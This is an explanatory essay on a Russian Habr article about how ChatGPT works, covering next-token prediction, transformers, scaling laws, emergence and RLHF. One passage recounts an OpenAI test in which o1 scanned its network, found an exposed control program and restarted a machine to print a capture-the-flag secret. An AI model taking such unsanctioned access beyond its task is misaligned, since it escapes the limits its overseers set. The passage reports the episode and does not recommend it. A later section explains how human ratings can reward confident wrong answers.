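# Igor Kotenkov and Pavel Komarovsky's Habr article on how ChatGPT works

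## What is the article, and who wrote and read it?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. It runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and it composes an answer by picking one continuation after another. Many people wanted to know how such a program could hold a conversation, and most of them had never read a paper on machine learning. Igor Kotenkov and Pavel Komarovsky wrote a long article for them in Russian on the technology site Habr. Its title is probably «Как работает ChatGPT: объясняем на простом русском эволюцию языковых моделей с T9 до чуда», or roughly "How ChatGPT works: explaining in plain Russian the evolution of language models from T9 to a miracle". Because the article covers ChatGPT, it can't have been published before the very end of 2022.

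Kotenkov and Komarovsky explain ChatGPT through its history. They begin with T9, the predictive typing on push-button phones, which guessed a word from a few key presses. They then cover scaling, or giving a model more parameters, training text and computation. Next they describe instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of answers to steer the model. OpenAI had announced models built with "humans in the loop" ten months before ChatGPT, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

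The historical order lets readers start without understanding neural networks, because almost everyone has watched a phone guess the next word. But a reader who gives up early may come away believing that ChatGPT is T9 with a bigger dictionary.

### The authors and their readers

Kotenkov writes Сиолошная (Sioloshnaya), a Telegram channel about artificial intelligence and modern technology. A later article gives a fair idea of his manner. In it, he jokes that he has reached his design capacity of "one longread about neural networks per week". The article is about o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in autumn 2024 (a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers), and prog.world carries a machine translation titled *Why OpenAI's New GPT Isn't Hype*. It ends by inviting readers to the writer's own channel, Sioloshnaya, so Kotenkov must have written it.

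One episode in that piece shows how he explains technical material. OpenAI had tested o1 on a "capture the flag" hacking exercise. Kotenkov first explains that in such an exercise someone hides a line of random characters in a system, and the contestant has to break in and read it. He then recounts that the virtual computer o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found the control program for the whole experiment, which a configuration mistake had left exposed. It used that program to start a fresh copy of the broken machine, with an altered command that printed the secret line. Kotenkov introduces the technical name, instrumental convergence, only after telling this story. The term refers to the tendency of a system with a goal to gather resources that help it reach almost any goal. He adds that nobody asked the model to do this, and that no strict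 rule forbade it.

He is enthusiastic about language models. In the same piece he describes, with some relish, how researchers devise a "complex" task to prove that models cannot plan or think, and a new generation solves it three to five months later. He also expects o1 to write much of the training data for its successors, a process he likens to a flywheel. His enthusiasm suggests that he would lean towards optimism about the models where the evidence was thin, though it doesn't make his explanations wrong.

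Komarovsky publishes under the name RationalAnswer. There is no record of how he and Kotenkov divided the writing, and no dated count of the article's views, bookmarks, votes or comments has been found.

Habr's audience gives some idea of the readers Kotenkov and Komarovsky had in mind. The site began in 2006 as a small Russian newsfeed and grew into a blog platform with, by its own description, a "multimillion" audience. That figure covers the whole site over many years, not the readership of any single article. Habr invites programmers and administrators, but also journalists, advertisers and managers. A good part of its audience does not program, which explains why two authors would write in plain language on a site with so many programmers.

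Early in 2023 the Russian press widely covered a scandal over a graduate of the Russian State University for the Humanities who admitted generating his thesis with ChatGPT. It had taken him 38 hours, and a check put the text's originality at 82%. The scandal gave university teachers a professional interest in how the program produced text, and lawyers soon had one too. In *ChatGPT, текст, информация* ("ChatGPT, text, information"), Комашко (2024) explained to readers of a law journal how language models work.

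### What else a Russian reader could find

On Linux.org.ru, a forum for Linux users, a user called goingUp started a thread about ChatGPT's abilities. One participant asked whether the program had really done what it described in an impressive reply, or had only written a text about how one might do it. The answer was that it had only written the text. Another participant passed on a colleague's verdict that ChatGPT answers like a student who wants to pass the exam, and deserves about as much trust. For anyone who wanted to know why, a participant recommended a two-hour video in English by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, calling it a "good technical explanation" with a working example in the programming language Python.

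Karpathy's video requires some technical background. In it he builds a small GPT from scratch, following the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind all the GPT models. His description, which Крупий copied into a Telegram post when the video had 445,049 views, warns that he assumes viewers know the basics of tensors (arrays of numbers) and PyTorch (a programming library for neural networks). The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram assumes less. His *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* opens with the statement that the program is "just adding one word at a time" and promises the big picture with few engineering details, though he also wants to examine how the program works internally and ask why it works at all. Kotenkov and Komarovsky assume the least. They explain how one kind of model led to the next, which a reader can follow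 without knowing English or what a tensor is. Their account doesn't give enough detail for a reader to build a model, whereas Karpathy's video does.

Habr also had material for people who wanted to build a model. In March 2023, its English-language section on artificial intelligence listed Open Data Science's *Building a GPT-like Model from Scratch with Detailed Theory and Code Implementation*, a fourteen-minute read with 400 lines of code and about 6,700 views at the time. Kotenkov and Komarovsky were not the only ones to start their explanation with the phone. Demush (2023), in *From Crappy Autocomplete to ChatGPT*, took a similar approach for English readers on 14 March, pointing out that phones had contained language models for years. The comparison with autocomplete was an obvious choice, and it is sound within limits that depend on four terms.

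### Language model, token, parameter, training

A language model puts a number on how likely a piece of text is. ISP RAS's *Основы обработки текстов* (2025), a course on text processing from the Institute for System Programming in Moscow, introduces the idea with the sentence «Из окна сильно дуло» ("there was a strong draught from the window"). A good model gives it a far higher probability than the same four words in a scrambled order. The lecture then breaks the probability of a whole text into a chain of smaller ones:

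P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a word and the upright bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the final word given all the words before it. After «Осенью часто идет…» ("In autumn there is often…"), a Russian speaker expects «дождь» (rain), and a decent model gives that word a high probability. A program that can supply each factor can calculate how probable a finished text is. It can also write a new text by choosing a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

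The smallest example in Russian comes from a school competition. An article in the *Proceedings of the competition "TRIZformashka-2024"* describes a model that has seen a single phrase, *mama myla ramu* ("mother washed the frame"), which generations of Russian children have met in their first reading book. The model looks at one letter and picks the next. Anyone can rebuild such a model with a pencil, by counting which character follows which in the phrase:

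| After | Next character, with its probability |
|---|---|
| m | a 1/2, y 1/4, u 1/4 |
| a | m 1/2, space 1/2 |
| space | m 1/2, r 1/2 |
| y | l 1 |
| l | a 1 |
| r | a 1 |
| u | end of the phrase 1 |

If the first letter is *m*, the table generates the original phrase with a probability of 1 in 4,096, which is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the first letter is *r*, it can generate *rama myla mamu*, "the frame washed mother", with the same probability. This second sentence is absurd but grammatical. In Russian the ending *-a* marks these nouns as the subject and *-u* marks them as the object, and neither *rama* nor *mamu* occurs in the training phrase. The competition article's main point is that even such a tiny model can sometimes appear to follow the rules of declension. The same table also produces *ramyla*, which is not a word.

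Real models process text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. According to a lecture by ISP RAS (2023), models that used whole words needed a huge vocabulary and still had to replace any word outside it with a placeholder. Using pieces of words allows a vocabulary of fixed size, such as 32,000 tokens, and removes the need for the placeholder. The Russian word «Интеллект» ("intellect"), for example, becomes «Ин», «телл» and «ект». The pieces need not mean anything. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters, joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full, which leaves frequent words whole and rare ones in pieces.

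A parameter is a number inside a model that training adjusts. In the pencil model, the parameters are the eleven probabilities in the table. A table quickly stops working as the context grows. With 32,000 possible tokens and a context of only two, a full table would need 32,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 entries, about 33 trillion, and nearly all would be zero because no one has ever written those three tokens in a row. A neural network instead calculates the probabilities with a formula. Its parameters are the numbers in that formula, and each can be used for many contexts. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters according to ISP RAS (2025), and nobody can say which word any one of them stands for. The table would need far more numbers than that to cover two tokens of context, while GPT-2 could take in hundreds.

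Training sets the values of a model's numbers. For the pencil model, counting was enough. A neural network starts with random parameters, takes in a stretch of real text and calculates probabilities for the next token. The training program then checks what probability the network gave to the token that came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 1.39 if the network gave the right token one chance in four, and 0.69 if it gave it one in two. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then goes on to the next stretch. In *Let Us Show You How GPT Works*, Bhatia (2023) let readers of the *New York Times* watch this happen with BabyGPT, a model trained only on the complete works of Shakespeare, nearly 900,000 words. BabyGPT continued a text letter by letter, and before training it produced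 gibberish.

Pre-training, the first and longest round of training, takes clusters of thousands of graphics cards for a model like those behind ChatGPT. According to ISP RAS, the later instruction tuning takes less than 0.1% as much computation.

After training, the program no longer needs the text. It can calculate probabilities for the next word after any sequence, even one that no one has written before. Even specialists in other fields get this wrong. Шеремет (2026), a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, defines a large language model as a chatbot that draws on a constantly growing store of texts and takes each next word from one of them, so that it fits the few words before. That would be a search engine that used only the last few words, and it could not continue a sentence if no one had ever written those words in that order. The mistake may arise because models reproduce some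 passages word for word if they appeared often enough in training, or because many chatbots can now search the web and put what they find into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. The web is a growing store of texts, but it is outside the model, which still calculates each next token from its parameters.

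## How does predicting the next word lead from phone keyboards to GPT-3?

The original T9, short for "text on 9 keys", worked out which word the user was typing but did not predict the next one. It first appeared on a device in 1997. A phone key carries three or four letters, so a single press is ambiguous. T9 found every dictionary word that fitted the whole series of presses and offered the most common one first. The presses 3-6-7-3 fit "Ford", "dose" and "fore". Someone who wanted "fore" pressed another key until it came up, and T9 ranked it higher the next time. The original ignored earlier words in the message, although some later versions learned pairs of words and would offer "food" after "eat".

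Russian speakers often use "T9" to mean any predictive typing or autocorrection. In that loose sense, T9 is a good comparison for GPT-3, because phone keyboards and GPT-3 both rank possible continuations by probability.

Phone keyboards and GPT-3 differ in how much text they can use. Demush notes that the basic models in phones go back only one or two words, so they lose the beginning of a sentence by the middle. Predicting the next word can also take more skill than the comparison with phones suggests. Тихомиров (2025), in *Большие языковые модели (LLM/БЯМ)*, a set of Russian lecture slides, asks students to complete "The first man in space was ___" and to choose between "I ate a fried nail" and "I ate a fried steak". The first task requires knowing a fact, and the second requires some common sense. Models write one token at a time, but researchers have since found evidence that they also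 prepare for later ones.

### From a table of counts to a network

The probabilities in the pencil model built on «мама мыла раму» ("mother washed the frame") come from counts that Plaksin printed in his 2024 article on the school competition. In this phrase, м is followed by а twice and by ы and у once each. Plaksin's own game involves no chance. It uses the most frequent pair first and sets each pair aside after use, so from the letter л it always produces «лама» ("llama"), a real word that isn't in the phrase. He warns pupils that the apparent intelligence is accidental.

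The article also shows why context matters. "It's raining" is a likely reply to a question about the weather, but much less likely if the question starts with "It's winter now". A table of letter pairs can't store that information.

A neural network has room for it because it calculates its probabilities. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors, so training on sentences about rain also improves predictions about drizzle. In a table the two words are unrelated entries. ISP RAS illustrates an older kind of network with «Осенью часто идёт…» ("In autumn there is often…"). It processes the words in order and condenses them into a single "context" vector, from which it calculates a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that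 add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose there were only three candidates, with invented scores of 3 for «дождь» (rain), 2 for «снег» (snow) and 0 for «трамвай» (tram, which can follow the same Russian verb as rain and snow). Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The loss, −log p, is then 0.35 if the real text continues with rain, 1.35 if it continues with snow and 3.35 if it continues with tram. If the word is snow, the correction raises its score in proportion to 0.740, the gap between its probability and 1, and lowers the scores for rain and tram in proportion to their probabilities, 0.705 and 0.035. The training program works back from these corrections to every parameter that contributed to the scores.

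Chatbots usually pick each word at random according to the trained model's probabilities, because always taking the most likely word tends to make the text repetitive. Here about seven answers in ten would continue with "rain" and about a quarter with "snow". Each chosen word becomes part of the context for the next, so a different choice near the start can lead to a completely different answer, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

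### Attention

A single context vector is a tight squeeze for a long text, and according to Demush it always ended up favouring the most recent words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which gives every token direct access to the others. ISP RAS uses the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired" as an example. To process "it", the network needs information about the animal. One attention step goes like this:

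1. The network multiplies each token's vector by three sets of parameters, which produces three new vectors. The query stands for the kind of information a token needs, the key for the kind it can supply, and the value for the information itself.
2. It compares the query of "it" with the key of each token by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Suppose this gives 6 for "animal", 4 for "street" and 0 for "because", and leave out the other words.
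3. It divides these by the square root of the length of the key vector. With four numbers in a key, that means dividing by 2, which leaves 3, 2 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, as it did for the autumn weather.
4. It adds up the values in those proportions and uses the sum to update the vector of "it", which now contains a good deal about the animal.

In the formula, Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the length of a key:

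Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Long vectors tend to give large products. Without the division, softmax would put almost all the weight on one token, and training could hardly correct that.

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel so that different heads could pick up different relationships. They stacked six layers of these heads, with a small network after each attention step that processes every token separately. They also added information about position to the vectors. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so without this information "mother washed the frame" would come out the same as "the frame washed mother".

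GPT models restrict each token to drawing on itself and the tokens before it. At "it", a GPT model can't use "tired", which comes later. If the sentence ended in "too wide", "it" would mean the street, but the model could take that into account only once it reached "wide". The restriction makes training efficient. Because no position has access to the token that follows it, the network can learn to predict the next token at every position of a text at once. Older networks had to process the text in order.

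Vaswani and colleagues built their model for translation. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics cards, it scored 28.4 from English to German on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That was more than two points above the previous best, but ISP RAS does not consider it a substantial leap in quality. The savings in training time had a larger effect because they made much bigger models practical.

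### GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI kept the transformer and the task of predicting the next token, but changed the model's size, its training text and how people told it what to do.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | How people gave it a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | about 117 million | fiction | further training for each task |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | web pages | a text to continue |
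| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | web pages, books, Wikipedia | a text to continue, often with examples |

GPT-1 beat specialised models on 9 of 12 language tasks. ISP RAS explains that OpenAI trained it in two stages, first on fiction and then on each target task, so Demush is wrong to say that nobody had trained it for those tasks. The second stage usually took thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

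For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, a rough sign that somebody had found them worth reading. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, credits GPT-2 with showing that one language model could do several tasks with no change to its parameters. GPT-2 could translate a little between English and French, although OpenAI had removed non-English pages from the training text and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 answered 4% of the questions correctly without such changes.

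In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept almost the same design for GPT-3 but made it over a hundred times larger, with 96 layers. They trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which they filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Wikipedia made up only 3%, although the model went through it more than three times.

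GPT-3's new ability was to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that only one word is missing, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues put solved examples before the question, such as a line about Alice visiting her friend, with "Bob" as the missing word. This raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. The previous record was 68.0%. With only one example, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none, perhaps because one example isn't enough to establish the pattern. The smallest model in the series did almost 20 points worse with examples than without.

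None of this changes the model's parameters. The examples become part of the context, and attention carries information from them to the position where the model predicts the answer, which shifts the probabilities. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns something new or only recognises a task it met in training. Their word puzzles suggest some real learning, because such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web and GPT-3 did better when given examples. When a random punctuation mark or space was inserted between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards.

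GPT-3 still only continued text. When Brown and colleagues gave it the first sentence of a news story, it often continued it as if it were a tweet, by writing replies. Putting three earlier news articles in the prompt solved the problem. Readers asked to tell the resulting short articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, barely above chance. The ability to answer plain requests came with InstructGPT, OpenAI's next step.

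### What more parameters and more text buy

OpenAI had evidence that a much larger model would pay off. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss L fell along a smooth curve as the number of parameters N grew:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. A tenfold increase multiplies it by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Halving the loss this way takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

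Because the loss is a logarithm, a small drop in it is a bigger improvement than it looks. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and about 1.60 for GPT-3's 175 billion. These correspond to giving the right token a typical probability of one in ten and one in five. The difference applies at every token, so it becomes large over a whole page.

The formula holds only if there is plenty of training text, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually because no model can predict human writing perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a minimum loss in the law and treats the law as a local fit to measurements, so the slope may differ in other conditions.

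Developers also had to decide how to split a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size. With ten times the computation, their results implied a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted the loss with one term for each shortage:

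L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term, so if a huge model is trained on too little text, the last term keeps its loss high.

They tested this with two models that took about the same computation to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%. Chinchilla also took less computation to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

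Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier advice partly to how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled their training runs. A training program normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so results taken partway through, while the adjustments were still large, made short training look worse than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Gopher and Chinchilla were the only comparable pair at large scale, which limits the evidence for the correction, but the difference between their results is wide. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was. Explaining GPT-3's success by its parameter count alone therefore leaves out the amount of training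 data, which is the other half of scaling.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

While the loss falls smoothly, some test scores seem to jump. In tests by Brown and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, while the 175-billion-parameter model solved 80.2%. GPT-3 probably hadn't memorised the sums, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems. Its mistakes included failing to carry a 1.

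Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. Their strongest example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

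Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps are a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric. For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and errors are independent, its share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, which makes the steady improvement look like a sudden leap.

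Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, they found the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They didn't think this finding settled the matter, because jumps also occur in multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get exactly right. But multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because a model gets no credit for moving the right option from last place to a close second.

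*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a better objection. It describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Some thresholds are therefore real, but this doesn't show that three-digit addition in GPT-3 involved one.

The dispute was still unresolved in 2025. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if scores jump on a pass-or-fail measure but rise smoothly on a finer one. *Emergence* (2025) supports Wei and colleagues' view and treats the comparison with a phase transition, such as water freezing, as more than a metaphor.

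Much of the disagreement depends on what the measurement is for. For someone who needs a correct sum, an answer with most of its digits right is useless, so the jump is real. A researcher who wants warning of what the next model will do should track the finer measure, which often changes first. Even the finer measure is of limited help. Wei and colleagues could see the loss improving, but they couldn't tell from it at what model size the scores would rise sharply.

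## How did instructions and human ratings turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT?

In January 2022 OpenAI published an example of GPT-3 failing at a simple request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with more requests, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, because on a web page such a line could well be followed by another exercise from the same list. But Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing what the user wants.

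GPT-3 often failed at tasks it was able to do. When researchers gave it a short program and asked what one of the lists in it was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, though it answered the question in about half of its other attempts. Careful wording of the prompt could improve the chances of an answer, and two of the researchers competed to find the best opening text, spending an hour each. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI instead changed the model's parameters to produce InstructGPT.

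### Three stages of training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each in three stages.

| Stage | Training prompts | What the labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 12,725 | a written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | a ranking of four to nine answers |
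| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | nothing |

In the first stage, labellers wrote the answers they would want to see, and the model learned to predict them token by token, much as in pre-training. Labellers also had to write most of the requests, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The model went through these examples 16 times. Its loss on unseen examples was already rising after the first pass, but people still preferred the answers of models trained for longer, so loss was a much poorer guide to progress here than it had been in scaling.

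Writing good answers is slow, so the second stage asked labellers only to rank answers that models had written. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with its last layer replaced, so that it produced a single score for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues trained it with this loss, averaged over the pairs:

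loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the labeller preferred, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ converts the gap between them into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, the gap of 1 implies a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the scores more strongly. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results, because only the gap matters.

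The reward model correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose rankings it had not trained on. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a labeller's choices nearly as well as another labeller would have.

The third stage needed no new human work. The model wrote an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI repeated this 256,000 times.

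There is a danger in pushing for high scores. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and outside that range it may give a high score to text that no person would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

reward = r − β log(P_new / P_start), with β = 0.02

P_new is the probability the model now gives its answer, and P_start is the probability it gave that answer at the start of the stage. If each token in a 200-token answer becomes 1.5 times as probable as before, the logarithm of the ratio is 200 × log 1.5, or about 81, so the penalty is 1.62. This is more than the gap between the scores of the two answers above. The model can still change a lot, but only where the score rises by more than the penalty.

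Reinforcement learning also made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger did not reverse these losses. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text reversed most of them. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with this mixture.

Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 units of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. OpenAI argued that so little training could not teach the model much that was new, and that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. InstructGPT's behaviour in other languages supports this. More than 96% of the training prompts were in English, and the rest were spread across more than twenty languages, including Russian. Yet when researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one,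 while GPT-3 produced a list of further story ideas. But InstructGPT still often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

### What changed, and what didn't

For users who wanted help with a task, human feedback improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples.

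Both kinds of feedback contributed. Instruction tuning alone beat GPT-3 with its special prompt, and the complete InstructGPT then won 73% of comparisons against the model with only instruction tuning. The choice of examples mattered too. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, large collections of academic language tasks with instructions that other researchers had assembled. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times in five. Ouyang and colleagues put this down partly to what customers wanted. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, whereas academic collections tend to contain questions with answers that are easy to mark.

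The evidence on truthfulness is more mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT models invented facts 21% of the time and GPT-3 models 41%. TruthfulQA is a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the first version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on this test "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the conference version, they wrote only "more often" and described the gains as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, so a model that people prefer isn't always more truthful.

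To test toxicity, researchers had the models complete sentences that might already be rude or violent. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic completions than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for offensive language, the largest InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, with an average score of 0.40 from an automatic rater, against 0.29. InstructGPT also did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. This pattern makes sense if the training mostly taught the model to follow instructions.

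### Whose preferences?

The human feedback came from a small, carefully selected group. OpenAI chose labellers partly for how well their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Most comparisons had only one labeller, so the data rarely shows where people would have disagreed.

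Customers also shaped the data, because most of the ranked prompts came from them. They had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees' contacts. The labellers who judged the answers didn't know these customers or what they wanted the answers for.

OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. The model had therefore learned more than the first group's particular tastes. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, so the result is weak evidence of what other people, such as teachers in Novosibirsk or patients looking for medical advice, would prefer.

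The labellers' priorities also differed between training and testing. While producing the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truth and harmlessness first, which it said was what it really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues left changing the training to match for later work, since that would mean teaching a model when to refuse.

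### What ChatGPT added

ChatGPT was trained with the same method as InstructGPT but somewhat different data, according to OpenAI (2022). Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had turned into dialogues. Trainers then talked to the chatbot and ranked alternative versions of its replies, and OpenAI repeated this process for several rounds. OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

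A chatbot continues a text that includes the earlier conversation, so a user can write "make it shorter" without repeating the request. OpenAI also claimed that ChatGPT could admit mistakes, reject inappropriate requests and challenge false premises. It illustrated this by asking InstructGPT and ChatGPT about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then imagined what might have surprised him. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows that ChatGPT could challenge a false premise but not how reliably it did so.

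OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, recalled in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that he and his colleagues hadn't wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

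The training method alone can't explain ChatGPT's popularity, because it was not new. Customers could use early InstructGPT models from January 2021, and a year later OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its paid service for developers. At about the same time as ChatGPT, OpenAI also released davinci-003, which VentureBeat describes as another GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF, but few people outside the industry have heard of it. Chatting was not new either. Customers already got GPT-3 to chat by starting the prompt with a line about a helpful and very friendly AI assistant and the first exchanges of a made-up conversation. ChatGPT users didn't have to write such a prompt, and the preview was free.

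The chat format and free access therefore account for most of the first million users, since people could try ChatGPT out of curiosity before they knew how good its answers were. The training probably did more to keep them, because a free website running the original GPT-3 would have answered many ordinary questions with a list of further questions. The better starting model also helped. OpenAI changed the model, the data, the format and the price all at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

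### Raters can like the wrong answer

The main objection to RLHF is that the reward model's formula includes which answer a person preferred but not which answer was true. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. A reward model that learns this preference exactly will score the wrong answer higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference. With β at 0.02 and no other influence, the best possible result under the penalty multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by e^(0.405 / 0.02), roughly 600 million. Real training stops before that point but moves in the same direction, so a modest bias among raters can become a much stronger one in the model.

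OpenAI had seen milder cases. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the weight of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused this by telling labellers to reward modesty about uncertain things. In its launch announcement for ChatGPT, OpenAI blamed long-winded answers partly on trainers who preferred them because they looked more thorough. It also acknowledged that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Instruction tuning can do similar harm. If a labeller writes an answer containing a fact the model didn't learn in pre-training, the model learns to make confident statements whether or not it has a basis for them.

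People often do prefer true answers, and the halving of invented facts suggests that their ratings pass some of this preference on to the model. But that improvement came in tasks where raters had the source text and could check answers against it. The objection is strongest where checking is difficult or where the answer is about the rater.

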